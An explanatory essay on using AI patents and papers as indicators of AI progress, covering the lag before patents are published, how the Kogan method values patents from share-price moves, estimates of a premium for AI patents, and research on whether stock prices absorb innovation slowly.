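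These factors apply to measures that grow exponentially, such as METR's time horizon. The Epoch Capabilities Index rises in a roughly straight line. On that index, an 18-month lag equaled 9 points at the pace of the older, non-reasoning models. At the newer pace it equals 21 points, slightly more than the gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5.

A forecaster who knows the lag can try to correct for it by multiplying the published figure by the growth during the missing months. That requires knowing the rate of progress in those months, which is often what the forecaster wants to find out. If the lag is 18 months and the forecaster assumes a doubling time of seven months when the true one is four, the corrected figure will still be just over a quarter of the true value.

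#### Constant and changing lags

An indicator with a constant lag gives the wrong current level of capability but still measures growth correctly. With an 18-month lag, two readings taken a year apart describe capability at two earlier points that are also a year apart, so the growth between them is correct for that earlier year. If the pace changes, the indicator shows the change 18 months late. A perfect patent indicator would have shown the acceleration of September 2024 in March 2026.

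A changing lag makes both the level and the growth rate wrong. If the lag grows by r months each month, then:

apparent growth rate = true growth rate × (1 − r)

The average wait for a final decision on a US patent application rose by 1.7 months in the 13 months to February 2026, or about 0.13 months per month. An indicator whose lag grew at that rate would show growth 13% slower than actual growth. If capability doubled every four months, the indicator would show it doubling every 4.6 months.

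Faster examination would cause a larger error in the other direction. Suppose that Schindler's AI agents cut the wait from 28 months to 12 over two years. Then r is −16/24, or about −0.67, and a true doubling time of four months would look like 2.4 months. Once the wait stopped falling, the apparent doubling time would return to four months. A forecaster who tracked grants would see AI progress appear to speed up and then slow down, even though only the wait had changed. However, grants would then understate the level by a factor of 8 instead of 128.

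Counting patent families by first filing date avoids this distortion, but the researcher then has to leave out at least the latest 18 months, because many applications from that period are still secret. Including those months would make filings appear to drop sharply at the end of the chart.

### Has any count of patents or papers run ahead of capability?

A paper can appear long before the capability it makes possible. The transformer preprint came out in June 2017, more than two years before Google announced that its search engine was using BERT and more than five years before ChatGPT. Someone who recognised its importance at the time would have had a valuable forecast, but thousands of other AI papers appeared that year, and most led to nothing comparable.

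No one appears to have shown that any count of AI patents or papers is a reliable leading indicator of AI capability. A convincing test would use only data that was available to outsiders at the time, because counts by filing date include applications that were then secret. To pass, a count would have to signal a change in the pace of progress, such as the one in 2024, before test scores showed it, and predict capability better than extending the trend in those scores. Magee and colleagues' citation method could not pass, because it predicts only average rates of improvement.

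In generative AI, capability has mostly come first: the surge in patents followed ChatGPT, and the surge in papers owes something to better models.

The patent office could report AI filings much sooner, because it receives applications long before it publishes them. Squires mentions that the office has used AI to classify patent documents since 2021, so it might be able to publish monthly totals of new AI filings without revealing their contents. That would remove most of the 18-month delay, but the totals would still miss most of the research at companies that patent little, such as OpenAI.

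## How much are patents and papers worth to investors?

Counting patents gives each one the same weight, although a few are worth a great deal and most are worth little. Economists try to correct for this by estimating what each patent is worth to its owner, usually from how the owner's share price moves when the patent is granted. This private value can differ from scientific importance. A patent on a minor advance can be very profitable if it keeps competitors out of a market, and an important discovery may earn its owner nothing.

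*Technological Innovation, Resource Allocation, and Growth* (Kogan, Papanikolaou and colleagues, 2017) introduced the standard method for estimating how much a patent is worth to investors. The paper applied it to 1.8 million patents that the US patent office granted to listed companies between 1926 and 2010, and the estimates now run to 2023.

### From a share price to the value of a patent

The method has six steps:

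1. Find the grant date. The US patent office grants patents on Tuesdays and publishes the list the same day.
2. Take the company's return from Tuesday to Thursday and subtract the market's return. The window is three days long because trading in a company's shares rises slightly in the two days after a grant.
3. Estimate how much of this return came from the patents. This filtered return is written E[v|R], the expected patent effect v given the observed return R.
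4. Multiply by M, the company's market capitalisation (the total value of its shares) on the day before the grant.
5. Divide by N, the number of patents the company received that day.
6. Correct for what investors already expected. If they thought a grant had probability p, the price should rise by only the remaining 1 − p of the patent's value.

Together, the steps give this formula:

value of each patent = [1/(1 − p)] × (1/N) × E[v|R] × M

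Kogan and colleagues set p at 0.56 for every patent because about 56% of applications succeeded between 1991 and 2001. The first term is therefore 1/0.44, or about 2.27.

Suppose a company worth $2 trillion receives 50 patents on one Tuesday and the filtered return is 0.01%, a gain of $200 million, or $4 million per patent. Multiplying by 2.27 gives about $9.1 million each. The estimate is proportional to the company's market value, so if the company were worth $20 billion and nothing else changed, the estimate would be about $91,000 per patent.

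A filtered return of 0.01% makes the arithmetic easy but is unrealistically low. Only about 1% of the filtered returns in the original sample were below 0.11%, and the average was 0.32%. At that average return, each of the 50 patents would be worth $291 million.

### How the filter separates patents from noise

The filter starts from a simple equation:

R = v + ε

Here ε is the part of the return unrelated to the patents. Kogan and colleagues assume ε follows a normal distribution centred on zero, so other news is as likely to be good as bad. They assume v follows the positive half of a normal distribution, so a patent never lowers the company's value and small effects are more common than large ones.

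The filter also needs δ, which is roughly the share of the variation in returns that comes from patents. Kogan and colleagues estimated it by comparing how much share prices moved around grants and at other times. Squared returns were about 1.5% larger around grants, which gives a δ of 0.0145, so more than 98% of the variation in returns in a typical grant window is unrelated to the patent.

From these assumptions, the filtered return is:

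E[v|R] = δR + √δ × σ × φ(a)/Φ(a), where a = √δ × R/σ

σ is the standard deviation of the noise, and φ and Φ are the density and cumulative probability of the standard normal distribution. For a company with a σ of 3%, the formula gives these results:

| Return over three days, minus the market's | Filtered return |
|---|---|
| −5% | 0.26% |
| 0% | 0.29% |
| +5% | 0.32% |

A company whose shares fell by 5% still gets a positive value for its patents, only about a sixth lower than if the shares had risen by 5%. Volatility matters more, since doubling σ to 6% doubles the filtered return of a company whose shares didn't move. The estimates therefore depend mainly on the company's size, its volatility and how many patents it received that day, and only weakly on how its share price moved.

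The filter attributes little of a price rise to a patent because the signal from patents is so weak, but this discards information about exceptional patents. In November 2001, Amazon received a patent on using electronic shopping carts to generate personal recommendations. Its shares rose 34% in two days, adding $900 million to its value, and Kogan and colleagues found no other news to explain the rise. If the normal noise in Amazon's three-day returns was 10%, the filter would attribute only about 1.2 percentage points of that rise to the patent.

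### Are the dollar values believable?

The median patent in the sample was worth $3.2 million in 1982 dollars, and the mean was $10.4 million. Kogan and colleagues concede that these values seem a bit high. They cite a survey in which European inventors valued about 68% of their patents at less than €1 million, though large listed companies may own better patents than the average inventor surveyed.

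Their own data give a stronger reason to doubt the estimated level. If noise averages zero, filtering should leave the average return about the same, but the average was 0.07% before filtering and 0.32% after. The assumed distribution of patents' effects, v, is probably responsible, because it ties their average to how much they vary. When Kogan and colleagues relaxed that assumption, the median value fell to $1.8 million.

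The annual totals also look too large. Take a company that receives patents every week, with a filtered return of 0.2% each time, which is at the low end of the normal range. Over a year, its new patents would be worth:

52 × 2.27 × 0.2% ≈ 24% of its market capitalisation

A large company is unlikely to add a quarter of its own value in new patents every year, so the dollar figures are unreliable estimates of what the patents are worth. They could still be useful if they rank patents correctly.

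### Do the values match citations and later growth?

Kogan and colleagues tested the ranking against citations from later patents. Patents with higher estimated values received more citations, but the relationship weakened sharply as the comparisons became stricter. The percentages below follow from their regression coefficients.

| Held constant, besides technology and year | Extra value when citations roughly double | Variation explained (R²) |
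|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 12.8% | 0.205 |
| Company size | 7.1% | 0.707 |
| Size and volatility | 3.8% | 0.790 |
| Size, volatility and company | 0.9% | 0.925 |
| Size, with patents from the same company and year | 0.3% | 0.952 |

With company size added, the model explained about 71% of the variation in patents' measured value, up from about 21%. In these data, differences in measured value therefore mostly reflect the size of the company that owns the patent.

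The link with citations in the last row is small but probably not a coincidence. Kogan and colleagues gave each patent a random grant date in the same year, recalculated its value and repeated this 500 times. The link averaged zero in these trials and was clearly stronger with the real dates. Share prices in the week of a grant therefore contain some information about patents, though very little about any single one.

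The values are a better guide to companies. Kogan and colleagues added up the values of each company's patents in a year and divided the total by the company's assets. A company one standard deviation higher on this measure grew 2.5% to 4.6% more over the next five years, depending on whether they measured profits, output, capital or employment. When its competitors scored one standard deviation higher, a company grew 2.7% to 5.1% less. Patent counts weighted by citations also predicted a company's own growth, but not the harm to its competitors. This is good evidence that the dollar values contain commercial information that citations don't.

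### What investors know before the grant

The correction for p assumes that investors already know what the patent is worth and are waiting only to learn whether the patent office will grant it. This was a poor assumption for most of the twentieth century, when US applications stayed secret until the grant. It is more reasonable for applications filed since late 2000, which the office normally publishes before granting a patent.

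Kogan and colleagues tested whether the change mattered by comparing patents filed in November 2000, just before the new rule, with those filed in December. The effect of a grant on volatility differed by 0.03 between the two groups, which was not statistically significant, and they concluded that publishing an application may reveal little. But 0.03 is about twice the main estimate of the effect itself, 0.0146, so the test was too imprecise to rule out that publication matters.

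Newer evidence from the pharmaceutical industry suggests that share prices react to an invention before its patent is granted. Dang, Motohashi and Zhao (2025), in *Patent Information Disclosure and Market Reactions*, found that prices reacted nearly as much when the patent office published an application as when it granted the patent. For inventions that also appeared in a scientific paper, the reaction was already sizable when the paper came out. An estimate of a patent's value based only on the reaction to its grant would miss these earlier movements.

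The stock price reaction to a patent grant may be an even poorer measure of an invention's value in AI, where papers usually appear long before patents. The transformer preprint was more than two years old when the US patent office granted Google's patent, so the share price that week could reflect news of the exclusive right but not of the invention.

Using one value of p for all patents also creates errors. The right multiplier would be 10 instead of 2.27 if investors were 90% sure of a grant, and about 1.4 if they thought it only 30% likely.

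### Patents granted on the same day

A large technology company can receive dozens of patents on a Tuesday, and the method gives them all the same value, even if one covers a better way to train models and another covers the shape of a button.

*Revisiting Stock Market Signals as a Lens for Patent Valuation* (Arora, Belenzon and colleagues, 2024) found that the method overvalues patents when a company receives few on one day. AI developers that patent little could be an extreme case. If a developer worth $1 trillion receives a single patent and the filtered return is 0.3%, the formula values that patent at $6.8 billion, even if it covers a minor product feature.

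Arora and colleagues point to a possible fix by Federle, Harhoff and Kreyer, who divide each day's total among the patents according to what is publicly known about each patent's quality. This makes the division more realistic but doesn't improve the estimate of the total.

*Simultaneous Information Releases and Capital Market Feedback* (Ahçı, Martens and Sextroh, 2022) found that the share price response to a patent grant was more informative for managers' decisions when their company received fewer patents that day.

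### Are AI patents worth more than others?

Using the Kogan method, Fang and colleagues also found that AI patents were worth more on average than other patents in both the United States and China. This was true for all seven branches of AI they studied. They argue that subsidies alone can't explain China's AI patents, because investors would have no reason to value patents that companies filed only to collect a subsidy.

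These are plain averages, not adjusted for the size of the owner. In the mid-2010s, the top 1% of owners held just over half of US AI patents. IBM, Microsoft, Google and Amazon are among the largest holders, and the formula multiplies by market capitalisation. Even if AI patents were no better than other patents, they would look more valuable because large companies own so many of them.

The differences between branches of AI also fit this explanation. In the United States, the gap was large in machine learning and language processing, where Microsoft, Google and Amazon rank near the top. It was smaller in computer vision, where the leading owners include Canon, Sony, Toshiba, Ricoh and Xerox, most of which are worth far less.

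The Chicago Fed's *Firm Growth from the Artificial Intelligence Boom* (2026) gives dollar values for US companies' patents between 1986 and 2019. The average AI patent was worth $71.5 million in 2024 dollars, compared with $51.3 million for software patents and $34.7 million for patents outside AI. These averages aren't adjusted for company size. The paper also defines AI very narrowly, by keywords in patent titles, and finds only about 600 AI patent applications in 2019.

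#### How much of the premium comes from the owner?

*The Value of AI Innovations in Non-IT Firms* (Chen, Shi and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence on this question. It covers almost 1.6 million patents granted between 2001 and 2023 to listed companies outside software and computer services. The label "non-IT" is loose, since makers of electronics, computers and industrial machinery held more than half of the AI patents.

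The average AI patent was worth $17.58 million in 1982 dollars, compared with about $11.3 million for other patents. The second figure follows from the average for all patents, $12.20 million, and the AI share of the sample, 14.6%. The premium for AI patents shrinks as the comparisons become stricter, as the table shows.

| Comparison | Premium for AI patents |
|---|---|
| Chicago Fed, plain averages | 106% |
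| Chen and colleagues, plain averages | 56% |
| Same industry and year, adjusted for size | 19.6% |
| Same technology class and year, adjusted for size | 13.7% |
| Same industry, technology class and year, adjusted for size | 6.6% |
| Same company and year | 0.4% |

The adjusted figures also control for volatility and research spending, so they don't show how much of the original gap company size alone explains. But size and the other differences between owners, industries and technologies clearly explain most of it. Earlier versions of the research also covered software companies and found somewhat higher premiums. Srinivasan (2024) reported 9% for patents in the same class and industry, while a seminar abstract for *The Value of AI Innovations* reported 10%, with a stronger result in the IT industry.

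The premium on AI patents has also grown. Holding industry and technology class constant, Chen and colleagues found no significant difference in value between AI patents and other patents from 2001 to 2006, but a premium of more than 10% for AI patents from 2020 to 2023. Investors may have come to expect more from AI as it improved.

A more direct test of whether patent values reflect AI capability uses AlexNet, which greatly outperformed earlier image recognition systems in September 2012. Chen and colleagues divided companies by how well AI suited their employees' work. After AlexNet, AI patents at the more suited companies rose in value by 32% relative to AI patents at the others, although the two groups had moved together before. We would expect this if investors understood that AI had become more useful. However, Chen and colleagues didn't compare AI patents with the same companies'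 other patents, so something else that made those companies' patents more valuable could have produced the same result. Their measure of suitability also came from a survey from 2020, when people already knew what deep learning could do.

### Can this method compare AI with other patents at all?

The 0.4% difference is weak evidence that AI patents are worth almost exactly as much as a company's other patents, because the method could hardly have produced a large difference. It assigns the same value to all patents a company receives on the same Tuesday, whatever they cover. Patents from different weeks of the same year can differ in value, but the filter removes most of that difference.

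Under the filter's formula, if a company with 3% noise had a return about 0.2 percentage points higher in weeks with AI patents, the estimated value of those patents would rise by only 0.4%. For a company worth $100 billion, those 0.2 points would be about $200 million, a large response to one week's patents. The 0.4% could therefore reflect a substantial premium for AI patents, but it could also come from something unrelated, such as AI patents arriving in weeks with fewer grants.

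Arora and colleagues point out that the method assumes all of a company's patents in a given year come from the same distribution of values. A researcher who uses the results to test whether one group of those patents is worth more than another has therefore already assumed that it isn't. If the groups do differ, the estimates will understate the difference, because the filter overvalues weak patents and undervalues strong ones.

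The method uses the same δ for every company, so it automatically assigns higher values to patents from companies with more volatile shares. For this reason, Arora and colleagues advise against comparing values across companies or industries. Chen and colleagues adjust for volatility and size, which helps, but an imperfect adjustment could still create or hide a premium as small as 6.6%.

Arora and colleagues don't reject the method itself. They find that it works well when patent value is used to explain something else, such as later citations, provided that researchers correct their margins of error. For comparisons between groups they recommend one of two alternatives:

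- A more general version of the filter allows two kinds of patent to have different distributions of value. It needs enough weeks in which a company receives one kind without the other. A company such as IBM, which receives AI patents almost every week, would contribute little.
- The researcher can skip the filter and compare share returns directly. This is simpler but much noisier.

The second approach is feasible for AI. If returns vary as much as they did in the original sample, detecting a difference of 0.1 percentage points would take roughly 12,000 company-weeks with AI patents and another 12,000 without. Thousands of listed companies have received patents over several decades, so there should be enough data. Fang and colleagues, Chen and colleagues and the Chicago Fed all based their premiums on the original estimates.

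No version of the method can value the patents of a company without listed shares, which excludes everything OpenAI has patented and everything Anthropic patented before November 2026. The AI premium therefore reflects investors' view of companies such as IBM and Microsoft, and isn't direct evidence about two of the leading developers of frontier models.

#### AI patents and company growth

The Chicago Fed also found that companies with more valuable AI patents, relative to their capital, grew faster. A one-standard-deviation increase in this ratio was associated with 1% more revenue and 0.8% more employment five years later. At the same estimated patent value, the link with growth was about eight times as strong for AI patents as for software patents in general.

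This doesn't show that the patents caused the growth. A patent's estimated value rises with the company's market capitalisation, so dividing it by capital gives a high ratio for any company that investors already expect to grow. Kogan and colleagues checked for this by dividing by market capitalisation instead, and their results were similar. The Chicago Fed doesn't report making this check. It found no lasting effect on whole industries, possibly because few companies in each industry had patented AI.

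### What are published papers worth?

A company can post a preprint on any day, without an official list like the one the patent office publishes each Tuesday. Much of the research on papers therefore compares companies rather than individual publications. The usual measure is a company's market value divided by the value of its assets, a ratio that economists call Tobin's q. A simplified version of the comparison is:

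log(q) = a + b × research spending + c × patents + d × papers

The coefficient d measures how much more investors pay for a company that publishes more than another with the same research spending and patents. Economists had already used this approach for patents. Hall, Jaffe and Trajtenberg (2005) found that one extra citation per patent was associated with a market value about 3% higher.

Simeth and Cincera (2016) found in *Corporate Science, Innovation, and Firm Value* that US high-tech companies that published more scientific papers had higher market values, even after controlling for research spending, patents and patent quality.

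Publishing could raise a company's value by helping it recruit scientists who want to be known for their work and by persuading customers that its products rest on sound research. But profitable companies may also publish more because they can more easily afford to give research away. A high d would appear in both cases, so a manager can't use it to tell whether publishing one more paper would raise the share price.

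The link between a company's research and its market value also changes over time. *The Decline of Science in Corporate R&D* (Arora, Belenzon and Patacconi, 2018) found that the market value linked to companies' scientific research fell between 1980 and 2006, while the value linked to their patents held steady.

#### When competitors use the research

Even a good paper can lower the value of the company that publishes it if competitors make better use of it. Suppose a new method adds $50 million to the profits of the company that invented it. If publishing the method lets competitors take $20 million of the company's existing profits, the company still gains $30 million. If they take $80 million, it loses $30 million.

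In *Knowledge Spillovers and Corporate Investment in Scientific Research*, Arora, Belenzon and Sheer (2021) studied about 800,000 corporate publications from 1980 to 2015, using patent citations to see whose inventions built on each company's research. Companies produced more research when their own inventions used it and less when their competitors' inventions did. We would expect this if spillovers to competitors make research less valuable to the company that produced it.

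The transformer had both effects. It improved Google's search engine but also became the basis of OpenAI's competing products. Google DeepMind delays strategically important papers, which fits this pattern because the delay gives the company time to use a method before others can.

None of these studies of corporate publications separates AI papers from other research, so their results may not fully apply to AI. A pharmaceutical company can publish a discovery and still keep competitors from selling the drug, because a patent on the compound is relatively easy to enforce. Patents on training methods are harder to enforce, so an AI company that publishes a method is likely to give away more of its value than a pharmaceutical company that publishes a discovery, unless the method depends on data or computing power that competitors lack.

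## Do prices absorb research at once or over months?

The Kogan method measures only how a share price moves in the three days after a patent grant. If investors need months to work out what research is worth, most of the response comes later and the method misses it. A delay would also give an advantage to investors who read patents and papers promptly.

### How to test for a delay

*Research & Development Expenditures* points out that if share prices reflect all public information, how heavily a company invests in research and development (R&D) should be unrelated to its future returns. The same should be true of its patents.

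If investors know that a company is good at research, its shares already cost more, because good research ought to make the company more profitable. Someone who pays that full price should earn only a normal return.

Researchers sort companies into groups by the quality of their research, using only information that was public at the time, and track each group's returns afterwards. If the companies with better research keep earning positive abnormal returns, their shares were too cheap at the start. The time until those abnormal returns stop is roughly how long prices took to absorb the research.

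### One portfolio from sorting to return

Cohen, Diether and Malloy (2010), in *Misvaluing Innovation*, tested whether investors take account of how well a company's past R&D has paid off. Their main portfolio works like this:

1. For each company, use eight years of accounts to estimate how strongly sales growth followed R&D spending from one to five years earlier. The average of the five estimates is the company's "ability".
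2. Find the companies in the top 30% for R&D spending as a share of sales.
3. From these, pick out the companies with high ability and those with low ability.
4. Buy shares in the high-ability group and sell short the low-ability group. Selling short means borrowing shares and selling them, in the hope of buying them back more cheaply.
5. Hold both positions for a year, then sort the companies again.

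Between 1980 and 2009, the high-ability group beat US Treasury bills by an average of 1.22 percentage points a month, and the low-ability group beat them by 0.32. An investor who bought $100 of the first group and sold short $100 of the second would have made an average of 90 cents a month before trading costs.

Some of that could come from other differences between the two groups, so Cohen and colleagues fitted this equation to the monthly returns:

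r = α + β × market + s × size + h × value + m × momentum + ε

Here r is the portfolio's return. The four named terms are the returns of the whole market, of small companies relative to large ones, of cheap shares relative to expensive ones, and of recent winners relative to recent losers. The term α, or alpha, is the average return that these four don't explain, and ε is noise. Alpha was 0.78% for the high-ability group and −0.15% for the low-ability group, so the difference was:

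0.78% − (−0.15%) = 0.93% a month

That is more than 11% a year, and most of it came in the first year after sorting. Returns then levelled off but did not reverse in the second or third year, as they would have if investors had overvalued the high-ability companies. Those companies also went on to produce more patents, citations and new products than low-ability companies with the same R&D spending.

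The size of the effect is very uncertain. The estimate is 2.3 times its standard error, so the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.1% to 1.7% a month. The high-ability portfolio averaged only ten companies. When Cohen and colleagues included every company with above-median R&D spending, it averaged 29 companies. The monthly difference fell to 0.55%, but the result was statistically stronger.

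### Efficiency, originality and shared technology

In *Innovative efficiency and stock returns*, Hirshleifer, Hsu and Li (2013) divided each company's patents, or the citations to them, by its R&D spending. Companies with higher ratios had higher stock returns afterwards. In an early draft of the paper, as summarised in LeCompte's *The Efficient Innovation Premium*, the difference in returns between companies with high and low ratios was 0.28% to 0.42% a month.

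Cohen and colleagues reproduced this result in their own data and found a difference of 0.32% a month. The difference came mainly from poor returns at companies with few patents per dollar, rather than high returns at the most efficient ones.

Patents per dollar would be a poor measure of AI developers' efficiency, because a company that keeps its training methods secret would look wasteful, while one that patents its employees' contest entries, as SoftBank seems to have done, could look extremely efficient.

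Hirshleifer, Hsu and Li later studied originality in *Innovative Originality, Profitability, and Stock Returns* (2018). They counted how many different technology classes each patent cited, then averaged the counts over all the patents a company had received in five years. A patent that cites work in optics, electronics and biology scores higher than one that cites work only in its own field. The average score was about 3 in the least original group of companies and nearly 10 in the most original.

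Shares in the most original companies returned 0.20% to 0.35% a month more than shares in the least original, depending on the adjustment for risk. The most original companies had higher profits for up to five years, but the extra share returns stopped after one year. This is consistent with investors taking about a year to recognise the companies' advantage.

The fourth study, Lee, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Technological links and predictable returns*, looked at how news spreads between companies that work on similar technology. The classic measure of similarity compares the shares of two companies' patents in each technology class:

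closeness = Σ(aₖ × bₖ) / √(Σaₖ² × Σbₖ²)

Here aₖ and bₖ are the shares of the two companies' patents in class k. Suppose company A has 60% of its patents in machine learning and 40% in chips, and company B has 50% in each. Their closeness is 0.98, where 1 means an identical mix. Company C has 10% of its patents in chips and 90% in drugs, so its closeness to A is 0.06. If B's shares rose 8% last month and C's fell 2%, the average return of A's peers, weighted by closeness, was about 7.4%.

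Lee and colleagues ranked companies each month by their peers' return in the previous month. According to a summary by the investment firm Alpha Architect (2019), the top tenth then beat the bottom tenth by 1.17% a month when all companies had equal weight, and by 0.69% when larger companies had more weight. If a company's share price had fully reflected the news about its peers when it came out, the peers' returns would not have helped to predict the company's return the following month.

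| Information used to sort companies | Period | Extra return per month | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Past payoff from R&D | 1980–2009 | 0.93% | mostly within a year |
| Patents per dollar of R&D | 1981–2006 | 0.28% to 0.42% | portfolio held for a year |
| Originality of patents | 1982–2008 | 0.20% to 0.35% | within a year |
| Returns of companies with similar patents | 1963–2012 | 0.69% to 1.17% | the following month |

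None of the four samples extends beyond 2012, the year of AlexNet, so they say little about how investors treat modern AI research.

### Why might prices be slow?

#### Limited attention

Investors can't follow every patent, and some may not notice a grant until it affects a company's sales. Chemmanur, Li and colleagues tested this in *Measuring the Economic Value of an Innovation When Some Investors Are Inattentive* (2025), using media coverage and Google searches to measure attention. When a company received more attention, its share price moved more on a patent announcement and drifted less afterwards. This is better evidence for limited attention than drift alone, because the theory predicts both changes.

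Chemmanur and colleagues combined the share price reaction to a patent's announcement with the later drift to estimate the patent's value. This estimate predicted companies' later performance better than estimates from the announcement alone, which suggests that the drift contains information about the patent. In *Why the Market Often Misses the Real Value of Innovation*, Wang (2026), one of the researchers, advises companies not to judge innovations only by the immediate share price reaction.

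In China, Rong, Weng and colleagues (2026) found in *Innovation, Transfer Efficiency, and Stock Returns* that patent counts predicted returns only at companies the state didn't own, where individual investors underreacted to patents. The effect was weaker at companies with more institutional or foreign investors, who are more likely to have analysts. *Long-term Growth Forecasts and Market Efficiency with Respect to the Innovative Efficiency*, by Chen, Shane and colleagues, found that analysts' credible long-term forecasts helped the market price patents per dollar more accurately.

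#### The cost of reading

Some investors may know about a patent and decide that it isn't worth studying. Sanford Grossman and Joseph Stiglitz explained in *On the Impossibility of Informationally Efficient Markets* (1980) why prices can't reflect all information if it is costly to obtain. If prices did, nobody could profit from research, so nobody would pay for it, and the information would never reach prices. Prices must therefore stay wrong by enough for investors to earn back what they spend on research.

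Suppose a fund spends $500,000 a year on specialists who read AI patents, and invests $200 million on their advice. The fund needs an extra return of 0.25% a year to cover the cost. If mispricing falls below that level, the fund is better off without the specialists.

The effort of reading patents doesn't easily explain the originality result on its own. The extra return averaged 0.29% a month, or about 3.5% a year, and the calculation only requires counting technology classes. But counting was much harder before 2001, when the standard database of patent citations came out. Until then, although the records were public, an investor would have had to assemble them from the patent office's publications.

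Trading costs can also allow the delay to persist. Suppose each trade costs 0.2% of its value. Replacing both the long and short sides of a portfolio once a year requires a sale and a purchase on each side, which would cost 0.8% a year, or about 0.07% a month. The portfolio based on technology links needs new rankings every month. If 80% of each side were replaced monthly, trading would cost 0.64% a month, almost all of the 0.69% return on the version weighted by company size. Lee and colleagues found that the effect was strongest where such trades are difficult.

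#### Compensation for risk

Investors may demand higher returns from research-intensive companies because their shares are riskier. The extra return would then compensate them for risk rather than show that prices absorb research slowly. Every test of market efficiency has this problem, because alpha, the return left after adjusting for risk, depends on how the researcher makes that adjustment. If it leaves out an important risk, compensation for that risk will look like a mistake by investors.

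The timing of the returns helps separate the two explanations. Hirshleifer and colleagues found that the most original companies earned an abnormal return of 0.18% in the three days around each earnings announcement. Those days make up about 5% of the trading days in a quarter but accounted for about 25% of the quarter's abnormal return. Payment for risk should normally arrive more evenly, while investors who have underestimated a company are most likely to find out when it reports its profits. The evidence isn't conclusive, because shares generally tend to rise slightly around earnings announcements.

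Their comparison of different companies is more persuasive. Among young companies and those with opaque accounts, which are hard to value, originality was associated with an extra return of 0.82% to 1.08% a month. Among companies that are easy to value, the difference was 0.07% to 0.19% and not statistically significant. Companies with original patents also had steadier profits, and the portfolio tended to do better when the market fell, so investors are unlikely to demand a high risk premium for holding it. Hirshleifer and colleagues still don't rule out that the extra return reflects a risk their adjustments missed.

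#### Chance

Finance researchers have tested hundreds of possible signals on the same share prices. At the usual 5% significance level, about one in 20 worthless signals will appear to work. A patent can be measured by its citations, classes, claims, text and age, so a researcher who tries enough combinations will find one that would have made money.

Cohen and colleagues tested whether their result was due to chance by trying their measure on other data. The difference in returns between high- and low-ability companies was 1.06% a month in the United Kingdom, 0.37% in Japan and 0.34% in Germany. In US data from 1974 to 1980, the effect was about as large as in the main sample, but it was only about one standard error from zero. When they replaced R&D spending with random numbers, the effect disappeared. These checks make chance a less likely explanation, although researchers who know what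 they hope to find have some freedom in choosing their checks. Data from after publication would provide a better test.

### Have the effects survived?

In *Does Academic Research Destroy Stock Return Predictability?* (2016), R. David McLean and Jeffrey Pontiff tested how well 97 signals from published papers predicted stock returns after the original studies' data ended. Compared with the years each study covered, average returns from trading on the signals were 26% lower between the end of the data and publication, and 58% lower after publication.

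Few investors had read the papers during the second period, before publication, so the 26% decline is a rough upper limit on how much of the original return came from chance. The further decline after publication suggests that investors began to trade on the findings. If the return found by Cohen and colleagues followed the average pattern, it would fall from 0.93% a month to about 0.69% before publication and 0.39% afterwards. This is only an illustration, since individual signals vary widely.

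Later replications disagree about how many signals are real. *Replicating Anomalies* (2020), by Kewei Hou, Chen Xue and Lu Zhang, tested 452 signals and found that 65% were not significant after reducing the influence of very small companies. *Is There a Replication Crisis in Finance?* (2023), by Theis Ingerslev Jensen, Bryan Kelly and Lasse Heje Pedersen, found that most of the signals it studied could be replicated. Very small companies have less influence on the value-weighted results for R&D ability and originality, because those results give most weight to large companies.

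Usman Ali and David Hirshleifer challenged the technology-link result more specifically in *Shared Analyst Coverage* (2020), which linked companies that the same analysts follow. Returns spread slowly between these companies too, and once Ali and Hirshleifer accounted for this, the technology links no longer added a significant return. Their result still supports the idea that news takes time to spread between companies, but it suggests that patents are only one way to identify the connections, and perhaps not the best.

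Few independent studies seem to have tested the other three signals on data from after their publication, so it would be unwise to assume that investors can still earn the original returns.

### Portfolios formed on AI patents

Only a few studies test whether AI patents predict returns. Chen and colleagues studied companies outside software and computer services, and formed a portfolio of those that had received many patents in the previous year, with a high share for AI. Between 2001 and 2023, the portfolio earned an abnormal return of 0.32% a month with equal weights, and 0.19% with more weight on larger companies. Companies with many patents but a low share of AI patents earned no significant abnormal return.

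Ahmadi, Kecskés and colleagues tested the price response over a longer period and in more detail in *Does Corporate Production of AI Innovation Create Value?* (2023). In the week after a company received AI patents, its shares gained an average of 0.064%, about the same as the unfiltered response that Kogan and colleagues found for patents in general. The average gain grew to 0.33% after four weeks and 1.17% after twelve.

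Stock price gains in the months after a company receives AI patents could be immediate responses to later patents rather than a slow response to the earlier ones. Companies with AI patents tend to receive them often. After one grant of AI patents, there was about a 75% chance of another within four weeks and an 85% chance within twelve.

Ahmadi and colleagues counted each company's AI patents over a year, waited at least six months, and tracked stock returns over the following twelve. From July 1991 to June 2019, shares in companies with the most AI patents returned about 0.5% a month more than shares in companies that had patents but none in AI. In further tests, the extra returns appeared to last about three years, much longer than the effects of originality or R&D ability.

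They also offer an unusual explanation for the delay, which is that investors may need years of results to notice that a company has become less risky. Producing AI inventions raised profits only briefly but made companies permanently less risky. A 10% increase in AI patents reduced the volatility of profitability by about 7% and that of share returns by about 2%. A less risky company should be worth more even if its average profit stays the same. If risk was falling, the high returns are also hard to explain as compensation for risk.

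This explanation depends on a complicated statistical method. A company's success could cause it to patent more, so to estimate cause and effect, Ahmadi and colleagues replaced the actual number of AI patents with a number predicted from research tax credits and from how well AI suited the work of employees in each industry. The predicted number was associated with higher returns even after they controlled for other company characteristics. The actual number, which investors could observe, was not consistently associated with higher returns in the equivalent test. An investor who simply counted AI patents might therefore have gained less than the 0.5% suggests.

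Both studies also identify AI patents with the US patent office's classifier, which wrongly labels many ordinary data-processing patents as AI. Some of what they measure may therefore be the returns of companies good at computing in general.

#### Did the delay disappear?

Ahmadi and colleagues found no significant drift in the most recent five years. Investors may have learned to value AI patents promptly. But the response in the first week was still small, so in that case they must have been pricing the inventions before the grant, perhaps when the application or a related paper came out.

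The change could also be noise. If the difference in returns between the two groups of companies has a standard deviation of 3 percentage points a month, its average over 60 months has a standard error of about 0.39 points. A true effect of 0.5 points a month would then be 1.3 standard errors from zero and would usually be statistically insignificant.

AI readers probably didn't cause the change, because the last five years of portfolio returns end in June 2019, well before ChatGPT came out.

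### Do AI readers shorten the delay?

If prices adjust slowly partly because reading takes time and effort, cheap and capable language models should make them adjust faster. Lopez-Lira and Tang (2023), in *Can ChatGPT Forecast Stock Price Movements?*, tested this by asking GPT-4 whether news headlines about 4,123 US companies from October 2021 to May 2024 were good, bad or neutral for each company's share price. The model's training data ended in September 2021, so it could not have included the price movements that followed the headlines.

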